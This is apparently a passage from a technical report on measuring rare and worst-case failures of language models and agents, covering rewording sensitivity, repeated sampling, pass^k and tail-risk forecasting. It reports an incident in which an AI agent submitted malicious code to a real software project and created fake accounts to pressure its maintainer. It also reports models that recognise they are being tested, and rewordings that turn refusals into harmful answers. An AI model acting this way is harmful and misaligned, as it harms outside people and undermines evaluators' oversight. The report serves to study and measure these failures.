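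Fu and Barez applied their finding about distance to training. Their method disturbs the model's internal representation of a request as much as possible without making the correct response much less likely, then trains the model to respond well despite the disturbance. Compared with ordinary training, the method raised the worst-prompt win rate from 1.4% to 2.0% for Llama 3 8B and from almost zero to 1.6% for Mistral 7B. Simpler methods did better. Training for consistency reached 3.1% on the Llama model, and adding reworded examples slightly beat the new method on Mistral, though both round to 1.6%. The best-prompt win rates were above 40%, so nearly all of the gap between the best and worst prompts remained.

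### Results on newer models

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) avoided random sampling by making models choose the most likely word at each step. They tested 13 models on factual and mathematical questions. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the rewordings, and two automatic checks discarded those that seemed to change the meaning. The table shows the results for GPT-4.1, in per cent. The last column gives the share of sampled rewordings on which human reviewers agreed with the automatic checks.

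| Questions | Original wording | Average of wordings | All wordings correct | Human agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 94.0 | 89.7 | 70.0 | 92.4 |
| MATH-500 (harder maths) | 94.4 | 90.5 | 84.6 | 94.6 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 76.3 | 73.7 | 58.5 | 98.0 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 38.3 | 37.4 | 25.0 | 96.9 |

The average score fell by at most about four points, while the share of questions answered correctly in every wording was 10 to 24 points below the original score. The average stayed stable because rewording turned some wrong answers right as well as some right answers wrong. Of the GSM8K questions that GPT-4.1 got wrong in the original wording, it got 22% right in most of the rewordings.

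Reasoning before answering made models more consistent. Qwen3 8B answered every wording correctly for 94% of MATH-500 questions with reasoning and 76% without. Faghih and colleagues also had models reword a question for themselves before answering. On SimpleQA, this raised the share of correct answers for six of seven models, usually by one to three points. But most of those models also answered questions they had previously declined. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9% to 12% while its wrong answers rose from 40% to 68%, which is worse for most users.

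In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested 46 models on instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. GPT-5 followed 95.9% of the original instructions, but followed all ten related versions in only about 78% of cases. The drop reflects more than rewording, because some versions added a requirement or changed the task, for example from "at least 400 words" to "around 450".

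*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) compared rewording with cruder changes on six multiple-choice tests. For each type of change, it used the version with the lowest average score.

| Model | Loss from rewording | Loss from typos and similar changes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.4 points | 6.5 points |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 5.7 points | 9.3 points |

These losses are drops in the average score over a whole test, so they could miss failures on some questions that are offset by gains on others. Romanou and colleagues also suggest that rewordings by a language model may make questions easier by replacing people's varied language with more standard wording. Real users' wording could therefore lower scores more than these figures indicate. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

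*Hallucination-R1* (2026) trained a generator to write rewordings that lead the small model Qwen2.5-3B into factual errors, much as other researchers trained opponents to beat KataGo. It then tested the generator's rewordings on other models, including GPT-5. On one set of questions that GPT-5 had first answered correctly, GPT-5 erred on 9.8% after one rewording and on 25.3% after the worst of five. On two other sets, the error rate rose from 7.3% after one rewording to 13.3% after the worst of five, and from 4.5% to 11.9%. Some of the original correct answers were lucky, so some of the errors after one rewording would probably occur with any second wording.

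### Rewording a harmful request

Rewording can also determine whether a model refuses a dangerous request. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had Grok-3 write 25 rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests, asking for plain paraphrases rather than attempts to get around safety training. They then estimated each prompt's failure probability, the chance that one response is harmful, by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the tested model and correcting for the difference between the two versions.

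Rewording a request often changed the probability of failure by several orders of magnitude. Llama 3.1 8B had an estimated failure probability of 1.3 in 10 million when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, and 28% when asked for the leading method to encourage xenophobic stances. A tester who tried only the first wording would need millions of responses to expect a single failure, while a user who typed the second would expect one within a few attempts.

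The researchers checked the worst rewordings by sampling responses directly from the ordinary models. The table shows the share of 100 requests that produced at least one harmful response in 100 attempts.

| Model | Original wording | Worst rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 17% | 64% |

This check matters because the lowest estimates are far too small to confirm by direct sampling. The comparison is biased towards finding the rewordings more dangerous, since it sets one original against the worst of 25 rewordings. It shows how widely the risk varies, but not that a typical rewording is more dangerous than the original.

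Angell and colleagues describe the rewordings as generally equivalent, but some of their examples are milder than the originals. In one, the user no longer mentions tricking a shop into a refund and asks for help to "proceed legally". A model could reasonably treat that as a different request. The two versions of the xenophobia request are much closer in meaning, so milder wording cannot explain every large change. All the models tested were small, and larger ones may vary less.

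### Is the sensitivity an artefact of scoring?

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the reported sensitivity to rewording comes from how evaluators mark answers. Some evaluators search a response for an exact expression, so they mark a correct answer in an unexpected format as wrong. Others use log-likelihood scoring, which ignores the written response and checks which listed option the model assigns the highest probability.

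Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 versions of the task instructions. On a set of science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy under log-likelihood scoring ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the instructions, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a language model judged the written answers instead, the standard deviation was half a point. Switching to the judge also raised the average correlation between rankings of the four open models under different instructions from 0.30 to 0.92. On maths problems, scoring rules that recognised equivalent expressions gave rankings as stable as the judge's.

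This is convincing evidence about instructions and average scores, but less so about individual questions, and some of the best evidence against it comes from the same paper. People marked the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 instructions. At least one instruction changed whether the answer was correct on 27% of questions overall and on 48% in GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. Changes in opposite directions can cancel out in the average, as in the example of the formal and casual requests, but a user with one question still gets a wrong answer.

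Using a language model as judge also adds a new source of variation. *JudgeSense* (2026) argues that evaluators need to measure the judge's own sensitivity before using it to remove a test's sensitivity. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), judges were often inconsistent when researchers reworded their instructions, even though people rated the versions as the same task.

The other half of the objection is that a rewording may change the question. *Say It Another Way* (2025) warns that automatic rewording can lose nuances, and proposes checks beyond general similarity of meaning. Even a low error rate can distort a worst-prompt score, because one faulty rewording can make a model fail the whole request. On GSM8K, Faghih and colleagues used an average of 8.4 rewordings per question, and human reviewers disagreed with the automatic checks on 7.6% of the sample. If those were all faulty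 rewordings and were spread at random, about half of the questions would have at least one, which is more than enough to account for GPT-4.1's fall from 94% to 70%.

Average scores on GSM8K fell by three to seven points for all 13 models, strong and weak alike, which is another reason to suspect that some of the reworded questions are faulty. The drop could also arise if the models had seen the original wordings in training.

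Faghih and colleagues replied with a stricter check, in which GPT-5 also had to agree that each rewording kept the original meaning. They report that their conclusions held, but the effect varied by model. With the stricter check, GPT-4.1's result on the original wording differed from its usual result across wordings on 2.0% of questions, down from 3.1%. The figure fell from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini, but only from 13.7% to 13.1% for Llama 3 8B. Faulty rewordings therefore probably explain a good part of the instability in the stronger models on this test, but little of it in the weaker ones.

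### Why more wordings give a lower minimum

As with the minimum over prompts, adding wordings can lower a request's worst score but never raise it. Cao and colleagues calculated the size of this effect for Llama 2 70B by averaging over every possible selection from their eleven wordings.

| Number of wordings | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst win rate (%) | 29.2 | 21.0 | 17.5 | 14.0 | 11.2 | 9.4 |
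| Best win rate (%) | 29.2 | 37.3 | 42.0 | 47.6 | 52.2 | 54.9 |

The same model's worst score is more than twice as high when it is tested on two wordings of a request as when it is tested on eleven. The researchers considered ten rewordings sufficient because the worst score falls more slowly as rewordings are added, but the tenth still lowered it by more than 5% of its value.

A worst-of-five result from *Hallucination-R1* is therefore not comparable with a worst-of-eleven result from Cao and colleagues, even if the tasks were the same. The problem can also arise within one study. One of the stricter filters that Faghih and colleagues tried cut the number of rewordings per question from 8.4 to 4.4. With fewer rewordings, the share of questions that a model answers correctly in every wording would tend to rise, even if all the discarded rewordings were sound.

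Evaluators can correct for the number of wordings if they have the separate results. If a model succeeds on c of a request's n wordings, the chance that it succeeds on all of k wordings chosen at random is

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. A model that succeeds on ten of eleven wordings fails the request when all eleven count, but passes 55% of the time when an evaluator picks five. Averaging this chance over all requests puts two studies on the same k, provided that neither has fewer than k wordings for any request. It does not correct for how the researchers produced the wordings, so five from a generator trained to cause errors may still be a harder test than eleven ordinary ones.

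## Repeated runs of the same prompt

A chatbot draws its responses at random, so an evaluator who collects only one can easily miss a failure. If the model fails on a prompt once in a thousand attempts, a single response has a 99.9% chance of showing nothing wrong.

Developers can remove most of this randomness by setting the temperature to zero (greedy decoding). Rabanser and colleagues attribute the remaining variation to rounding errors, which change with the number of other requests the server is handling. A single changed word early in a task can alter everything an agent does afterwards.

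### The failure probability of a prompt

If a prompt's failure probability (the chance that one response shows the unwanted behaviour) is p and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one failure in k responses is

1 − (1 − p)^k

| Failure probability | 1 response | 100 responses | 1,000 responses | 10,000 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
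| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.001% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

A failure that occurs once in 100,000 responses to a prompt usually won't appear in a sample of 10,000. If users send that prompt a million times, they will see about ten failures.

Angell and colleagues measured how much harmful behavior a test misses when it collects only one response per request. They gave five small models 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without any tricks to get around the models' safety training. They collected one greedy response to each request, then 10,000 random ones at temperature 1. A judge model scored every response from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted scores of 0.75 or more as harmful. The table shows the share of requests with at least one harmful response.

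| Model | One greedy response | 10,000 random responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The 74.0% for Llama 3.1 8B is the share of requests that produced at least one harmful response out of 10,000, not the share of responses that were harmful. A request that produced one harmful response counts the same as a request that produced 9,000.

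The two columns differ in both how the models chose their words and the number of responses. A greedy response is not a random draw, so it can be harmless even if a tenth of random responses are harmful. The number of responses also matters, because the share of requests with at least one harmful response rose steadily for every model as the researchers drew more random responses.

Mistakes by the judge are a more serious concern. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000, it will flag at least one response on 63% of requests even if the model never fails. But the same judge flagged at least one response on only 17.9% of requests to Olmo, so it can have wrongly flagged at most about one in 50,000 of Olmo's responses. At that error rate, its mistakes could not account for most of Llama 3.1 8B's 74.0%. However, the judge may make more mistakes on one model's style of writing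 than on another's.

The ranking of the models also changed with the number of responses per request. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B tied on greedy responses. With randomly sampled responses, Llama at first failed on fewer requests than Qwen, but after 1,000 responses it failed on more. This can happen when one model fails often on a few requests and another fails rarely on many. The first may produce more harmful responses in total, but a persistent user can get more kinds of harmful help from the second. Which model is safer therefore depends on whether users ask once or keep trying.

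### Measuring rare failures with fewer responses

Sampling each of 313 requests 10,000 times takes more than three million responses per model. Angell and colleagues reduced this number with importance sampling, a standard statistical method for rare events. They used it to estimate the risk of the rewordings from the responses of a deliberately unsafe version of the model.

Let p(x) be the probability that the tested model gives response x, and q(x) the probability that the unsafe version gives it. Let h(x) be 1 if the judge considers x harmful and 0 otherwise. The failure probability is the total probability of all the harmful responses. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) leaves this total unchanged:

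Σ p(x) h(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x) / q(x)] × h(x)

The right-hand side is an average over responses from the unsafe version, so k such responses give the estimate

(1/k) × Σ_i [p(x_i) / q(x_i)] × h(x_i)

Suppose only one harmful response is possible. The tested model gives it once in 10,000 attempts, and the unsafe version gives it half the time. Each harmful response then has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5, or 0.0002. Among 500 responses from the unsafe version, about 250 will be harmful, so the estimate will be about 250 × 0.0002 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. A sample of 500 responses from the tested model itself would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful ones.

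The method works well only if the unsafe version fails in the same ways as the tested model. An ideal unsafe version would give only harmful responses, in the same proportions as the tested model does. Every weight would then equal the failure probability, so one response would be enough, but building such a model would require knowing that probability in advance. If the unsafe version rarely gives the harmful responses most typical of the tested model, most samples will give an estimate that is too low. An occasional sample will contain a response with a huge weight and give an estimate that is far too high. If the unsafe version can never give some of these harmful responses, the estimate will leave them out.

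On the harmful requests, estimates from 1,000 responses by the unsafe version generally agreed with estimates from 10,000 direct responses. Across all their tests, Angell and colleagues report that the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer responses. They also measured sycophancy and made-up facts, using 20 leading questions for each, and the method helped most with sycophancy, which was rarer.

The direct estimates used as the standard were uncertain. Ten failures in 10,000 responses are compatible with a true rate between about 5 and 18 in 10,000. The researchers also left out requests on which direct sampling found no failures, so the comparison does not test the method on the rarest failures.

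The researchers built their unsafe versions from the models' parameters, which outsiders do not have for most commercial chatbots. A developer could use the method on its own models. So far, Angell and colleagues have tested it only on small models that answer single questions without reasoning first. Applying it to agents that work through many steps would also require a model of how users and software respond to them.

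### Success on every run

A company whose agent handles refunds or bookings needs to know whether the agent will complete the same task correctly every time. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, proposed measuring this with pass^k, the chance that all k runs of a task succeed, averaged over tasks. Programming benchmarks often use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. The two are easy to confuse. For example, *Beyond pass@1* (2026) quotes a pass^8 score from τ-bench as "pass@8", and the same score would be far less impressive on that measure.

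Agent G succeeds with probability 0.8 on every task, while agent H always solves 80% of tasks and never solves the others. Much like policies A and B, the two agents have the same average success rate but very different scores.

| | Agent G | Agent H |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| pass^2 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| pass^8 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| pass@8 | over 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Average on the worst fifth of tasks (CVaR at 0.2) | 0.80 | 0 |

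H is perfectly consistent across runs and very inconsistent across tasks, while G is the reverse. An agent with a high pass^8 can therefore still have a bad tail over tasks, and one with a high CVaR over tasks may not succeed twice in a row. *SEATauBench* (2026), a test of agents in Southeast Asian languages, measures robustness by dividing pass^k by average success. With k = 8, this ratio is 1 for H, even though H fails every run on a fifth of its tasks, and 0.21 for G.

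Most agents fall between these extremes. If an agent's average success is m, its pass^k lies between m^k, when every task is equally hard, and m, when it solves each task either always or never. Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4o, OpenAI's best model at the time, solved 61% of 115 online-shop tasks on average and had a pass^8 of about 25%. Its pass^8 could have been anywhere from 2% to 61%, so GPT-4o was fairly dependable on some tasks and inconsistent or unsuccessful on others. In *IDA-Bench* (2025), a test of data analysis, DeepSeek-V3 solved 25% of tasks on one run but only 5% on all three runs. The possible range was 1.6% to 25%, so it was closer to G. The paper suggests that some of DeepSeek-V3's successes were partly luck.

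The τ-bench score reflects both the agent's randomness and changes in the customer's wording. Yao and colleagues set the agent's temperature to zero and had another language model play the customer at temperature 1. The customer wanted the same thing in every run but phrased it differently, so much of the variation probably came from the conversation. This makes the test more realistic, since real customers vary too, but it makes the effect of repetition hard to separate from the effect of wording.

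Evaluators can estimate pass^k with the formula that corrects for the number of wordings, C(c, k) / C(n, k), where c is now the number of successes in n runs. Raising the observed success rate to the power k overestimates pass^k. With ten runs per task, this method gives agent G an average pass^8 of 0.29 instead of 0.17.

A developer who changes an agent also needs to know which tasks it has started or stopped solving reliably. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) calls a task consistently solved if every run succeeds, and compares agents task by task with a McNemar test, which ignores tasks whose status stayed the same. If an agent starts consistently solving twelve tasks after a change but stops consistently solving ten others, the total rises by only two, although 22 tasks changed. The test compares the twelve with the ten. A difference that small could easily be chance,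 so the developer would have little reason to think the new version is more reliable.

### The worst of several graded answers

Evaluators often give medical advice a graded score because it is rarely just right or wrong. HealthBench, a benchmark that OpenAI developed with 262 physicians, contains 5,000 health conversations and more than 48,000 scoring criteria. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a public version of the test, gives the example of a woman with diabetes who is afraid of insulin injections. An answer can earn 22 points, including seven for explaining how to monitor her blood sugar safely, and loses eight for inventing clinical information. A perfect answer scores 1. An otherwise perfect answer that omits the monitoring advice and invents clinical information scores 7/22, or 0.32.

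Worst-at-k is the lowest score that an evaluator should expect among k responses to the same prompt. Suppose a model answers this woman ten times, with nine perfect answers and one that scores 0.32. Its average is 0.93. If the evaluator picks five of the ten answers at random, the bad one is among them half the time, so worst-at-5 is 0.66. Worst-at-10 is 0.32. In general, if the n scores in order from lowest to highest are s₁ to s_n, then

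worst-at-k = Σ_i s_i × C(n − i, k − 1) / C(n, k)

The fraction is the chance that s_i is the lowest of the scores the evaluator picks. When every score is 0 or 1, worst-at-k equals pass^k.

In December 2025, Inspect Evals ran HealthBench on 250 conversations, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and o3 both averaged about 0.50. Worst-at-k, the lowest score among k answers to the same prompt, would show whether the models gave mediocre answers every time or alternated between excellent and useless ones.

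*A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025) used worst-at-k on 60 medical cases, with ten responses to each. MedGPT, a model built for medicine, lost about a third of its score as k rose from one to ten. Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3-235B each lost two thirds, and Claude 3.7 scored below 0.1 at k = 10. At that point, the score depends on only one response per case, so a single grading mistake can lower it. These models are all more than a year old.

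*Bridging the Knowledge-Action Gap by Evaluating LLMs in Dynamic Dental Clinical Scenarios* (2026) found that the size of the drop depended on the type of task. Models were fairly stable on multiple-choice questions, less stable on open questions about clinical guidelines, and least stable in multi-turn conversations. The paper suggests that models in long conversations sometimes fail to ask for information or lose track of what they have learned. Worst-at-k can never rise as k grows, so only the size of the drop is informative, though the paper treats the fact that every model's score dropped as a sign of hidden failures.

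### Accuracy has improved faster than reliability

Rabanser and colleagues tested whether newer models are also more reliable. They compared 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, which involve web browsing and working with files, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. The researchers left out τ-bench's other 24 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in them, such as wrong answer keys. They ran each of the remaining tasks five times.

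They calculated twelve metrics in four groups:

- **Consistency:** whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use similar actions, take them in a similar order, and cost a similar amount.
- **Robustness:** how well the agent copes with faulty tools, changed data formats and reworded instructions.
- **Predictability:** three measures of whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results.
- **Safety:** how often the agent breaks rules, and how serious the violations are.

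Accuracy rose substantially over the 24 months. The overall reliability score, which averages the first three groups, rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The agents' confidence matched their results better in newer models, but whether an agent completed a task still varied from run to run.

The overall score is a blunt measure of this problem. Consistency of outcomes makes up only one ninth of it. Another two ninths come from coping with faulty tools and changed formats, where most models already scored close to the maximum and had little room to improve. The separate result for outcomes is more informative. For each task with success rate p, the researchers calculated

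(2p − 1)²

and averaged the results. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Agent G scores 0.36 and agent H scores 1. These are the values for exact success rates. With only five runs per task, chance raises the scores, so an agent that succeeds half the time would score about 0.2 instead of 0.

Outcome consistency was low for all the models, and the newest did not reliably improve on both benchmarks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and therefore vary more. A simpler possible explanation is the formula, which gives a perfect consistency score to a model that fails a task every time and zero to one that solves it half the time. Some models may therefore have become less consistent because they improved.

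For the same reason, the metric depends on accuracy, although the researchers intend it to be independent. An agent with 95% accuracy scores at least 0.81 however its failures are distributed, while one with 50% accuracy can score anything from 0 to 1. Pass^k gives no credit for consistent failure, but it also rises with accuracy. Reporting it beside average success lets readers see both consistency and accuracy.

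Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average can hide rare catastrophes, but their safety score is also an average. They multiply the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity of those violations, then subtract the result from 1. A minor violation has a severity of 0.25 and a severe one has a severity of 1. An agent with a severe violation in 1% of tasks therefore scores 0.99, the same as an agent with a minor violation in 4% of tasks, so the number of severe violations is more useful than the score. In the τ-bench tasks, severe violations were rare and newer models broke fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common problem. A language model judged the violations, so these counts also depend on its accuracy.

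### Replaying a failure to measure its rate

A failure in one run shows that a model can fail, but not how often. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) use incident reports to classify causes, but do not calculate rates from them unless they know how many times the system ran. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) knew the number of runs for an incident in July 2026, and it then replayed the incident to learn more.

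AISI was testing whether agents could retrieve protected data from a simulated computer network, but the agents also had access to the real internet. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, ten of 122 runs involved unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine such runs among the 43 runs of its model Claude Mythos 5. That is 21%, but with only 43 runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

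In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted that run from just before the model submitted the code. They gave the model a summary of its earlier work and a simulator in place of the internet. In some versions, they included as many as 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. They ran nine versions 25 times each, for a total of 225 runs per model.

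Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs with 16 clarifications, which is compatible with a true rate as low as 86%. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs. The model's answers to questions were a poor guide to what it would do, since it often said the attack would harm a real person when the researchers asked it directly in the same situation.

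These rates apply to a model that is already about to attack, so they don't measure how often a new run would reach that point. For a broader estimate, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated security challenges and ran each one two to five times per model. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge.

| Model | Runs | Attempted attacks |
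|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

These runs also started partway through, with a summary of failed attempts to solve the challenge. An agent that has run out of legitimate options may be more likely to attack, so the 60% is not an estimate for ordinary use. Mythos 5 could also have reached 60% by attacking in every run of 60 of the 100 challenges, or in some runs of all 100. A developer would need the results for each challenge to know whether blocking a few situations would prevent most attacks.

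GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 both have zeros in the table, but their written reasoning differed. GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an account, so it might attack where that is easier. Claude Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. With zero attacks in 300 runs, the true rate could still be about 1%, or higher if runs of the same challenge tend to have similar outcomes. The 8% for Opus 4.8 may be too low because most of its runs ended early, when the model reached the limit on how much text it could process.

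Some models may also have behaved differently because they recognised the test. In 2% of runs, Mythos 5 considered in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment test. Newer Anthropic models did so much more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues cannot tell how much of the drop from 60% to nearly zero comes from better behaviour rather than from recognising the test. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its 32% may not reflect what it would do on the real internet. More runs would make these percentages more precise but would not remove either source of error.

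## Forecasting failures that the test set did not contain

A failure too rare to appear in any affordable test can still happen often in use. If a model fails on one prompt in a million and users send it a million prompts, the expected number of failures is one. The chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 = 63%

If a model fails on one prompt in a million, the expected number of failures in a million prompts is 1. Angell and colleagues use this number as the chance of seeing at least one failure, but that approximation works only when the expected number is small. With a billion prompts, users would see about 1,000 failures, while a developer who tests 10,000 prompts has a 1% chance of seeing any. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that behaviour that never occurred during development is therefore likely to become prominent once the public uses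 a model.

A test without failures can still help predict failures if the evaluator records how close the model came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use such near misses in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to forecast the worst failures among many more prompts than they tested.

### Three kinds of risk at scale

Suppose that users send n prompts, and that prompt i has failure probability p_i. Jones and colleagues define three risks:

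- **Worst-query risk** is the highest failure probability among the n prompts, max p_i.
- **Behaviour frequency** is the share of prompts whose failure probability exceeds a threshold τ, such as 0.5.
- **Aggregate risk** is the chance of at least one failure if the model answers every prompt once, 1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_n).

Two models with the same aggregate risk can need different remedies. In this example, each model receives 10,000 prompts.

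| | Model K | Model L |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probabilities | 0.0001 on every prompt | 0.63 on one prompt, 0 on the rest |
| Worst-query risk | 0.0001 | 0.63 |
| Behaviour frequency at τ = 0.5 | 0 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Aggregate risk | 63% | 63% |

Blocking one prompt would make L safe but would barely reduce K's risk. Jones and colleagues found K's kind of risk in their own tests, where the aggregate risk could be high even though no single prompt was likely to cause a failure.

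All three risks can be calculated from the quantiles of the failure probability. Let Q(n) be the failure probability that one prompt in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues use Q(n) as their forecast of the worst-query risk among n prompts. For the behaviour frequency, they find the n at which Q(n) equals the threshold τ and take 1/n. For the aggregate risk, they simulate future prompts by drawing failure probabilities at random. They draw from the test results for ordinary prompts and from the forecast for prompts rarer than one in m, where m is the number of prompts in the test.

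### Fitting a line to the worst prompts

The forecast has five steps. All logarithms here are natural.

1. Estimate the failure probability p of each of the m test prompts.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p). The score is −1.93 for p = 0.001, −1.53 for p = 0.01 and 0.37 for p = 0.5. It has no upper limit, so a line through the scores can never predict a probability above 1.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, estimate the survival probability S, the share of all possible prompts that would score higher. The i-th highest score gets S = i/(m + 1).
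4. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, by least squares. Its slope a is negative because high scores are rare.
5. Extend the line. One prompt in n exceeds the score Q_ψ(n), so S = 1/n at that score and −log n = a Q_ψ(n) + b. Therefore

Q_ψ(n) = −(log n + b) / a

and the matching failure probability is Q(n) = exp(−exp(−Q_ψ(n))).

Jones and colleagues print the formula for Q_ψ(n) with −b instead of +b. This appears to be a misprint, because −b does not follow from the line before. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) later tested the method on other models in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, and they use +b, as this report does.

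Suppose that 1% of prompts have a failure probability above 0.001, and 0.1% have one above 0.01. Between these points, −log p falls by a third, from 6.91 to 4.61. If the trend follows a straight line, −log p falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts.

| One prompt in | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log p | 6.91 | 4.61 | 3.07 | 2.05 | 1.36 |
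| Failure probability p | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.26 |

A developer whose worst prompt among 1,000 had a 1% failure probability would therefore expect about one prompt in 100,000 to fail at least 13% of the time, and about one in 47 million to fail at least half the time.

The line in this example has a = −5.68 and b = −15.58. With the sign as printed, the formula would give the top 1% of prompts failure probabilities above 0.97, although the example started from 0.001.

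Small changes in the test results have a large effect on the forecast. If the top 0.1% of prompts had a failure probability above 0.02 instead of 0.01, the forecast for one prompt in 100,000 would rise from 0.13 to 0.29.

### Why a straight line might be right

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives a partial justification. According to one of its main theorems, the highest value in a large sample follows one of three types of distribution after suitable rescaling, under fairly general conditions. For one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the chance of exceeding a high level x is approximately

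exp(−(x − μ)/β)

where μ sets the location and β the spread. The logarithm of this chance is a straight line in x, with a = −1/β and b = μ/β.

Jones and colleagues assume that failure scores belong to the Gumbel type, which the theorem does not establish. They argue for this by analogy with the training of language models, where the logarithm of a model's prediction error tends to fall in a straight line as the logarithm of the computation grows. Looking for the worst of n prompts resembles a search that runs longer as n grows. The analogy makes the assumption plausible but doesn't prove it.

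Even a distribution of the Gumbel type, such as the normal distribution, can have a curved tail at realistic sample sizes. The normal distribution's tail thins out faster than a straight line, so a straight-line forecast would be too high.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues first tested requests for dangerous information about ten chemicals and nine biological agents. For each chemical or agent, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety training wrote 100,000 prompts. The researchers made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these prompts and checked the forecasts against results on up to 90,000 others. In most of these tests, a "failure" meant producing one particular sentence that revealed the information, because the probability of a given sentence can be computed without sampling responses.

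The researchers' second test concerned ordinary use. They generated 100,000 system prompts, which are the instructions a company uses to adapt a chatbot to a job such as sales or medical advice. The model then answered questions by choosing between two options, one of which was misaligned, such as resisting a shutdown or seeking more power.

The researchers used a log-normal forecast as a baseline. It assumes that the scores ψ are normally distributed and estimates their mean and standard deviation from all the test prompts, so typical prompts influence it more than the worst ones. The table shows the average log error, where 1 means a forecast was off by a factor of ten in either direction.

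| Test | Forecast of | Line through the top ten | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous information | Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Dangerous information | Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Dangerous information | Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned choices | Worst-query risk, single questions | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned choices | Worst-query risk, sets of ten questions | 0.10 | 0.14 |
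| Misaligned choices | Behaviour frequency | 1.05 | 4.1 |

The line was more accurate than the baseline in every row, but a log error of 1.7 is still a factor of 50. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual worst-query risk, so a minority must have been wrong by several orders of magnitude. Going from 100 to 1,000 test prompts cut the line's log error by 0.68 and the baseline's by only 0.08.

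On requests for dangerous information, the line underestimated the worst-query risk in 34% of cases and the log-normal forecast in 72%. Even a perfect estimate of Q(n) would be too low in 63% of cases, because that is the chance that at least one of n prompts exceeds it. Jones and colleagues instead say that an unbiased method would underestimate the risk in half of cases. Compared with 63%, the line's rate of 34% suggests that its forecasts are usually too high, which is the safer error for a developer deciding whether to release a model.

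The small log errors on misaligned choices are less impressive than they look, because large actual probabilities leave little room for log error. A forecast of 0.5, for example, can be too low by at most a factor of two. In the cases that matter most, where no test prompt had reached 0.5, the log error was 0.19 for the line and 0.28 for the baseline. On sets of ten questions, the baseline was slightly better in absolute terms, with an average error of 0.06 against 0.07 for the line.

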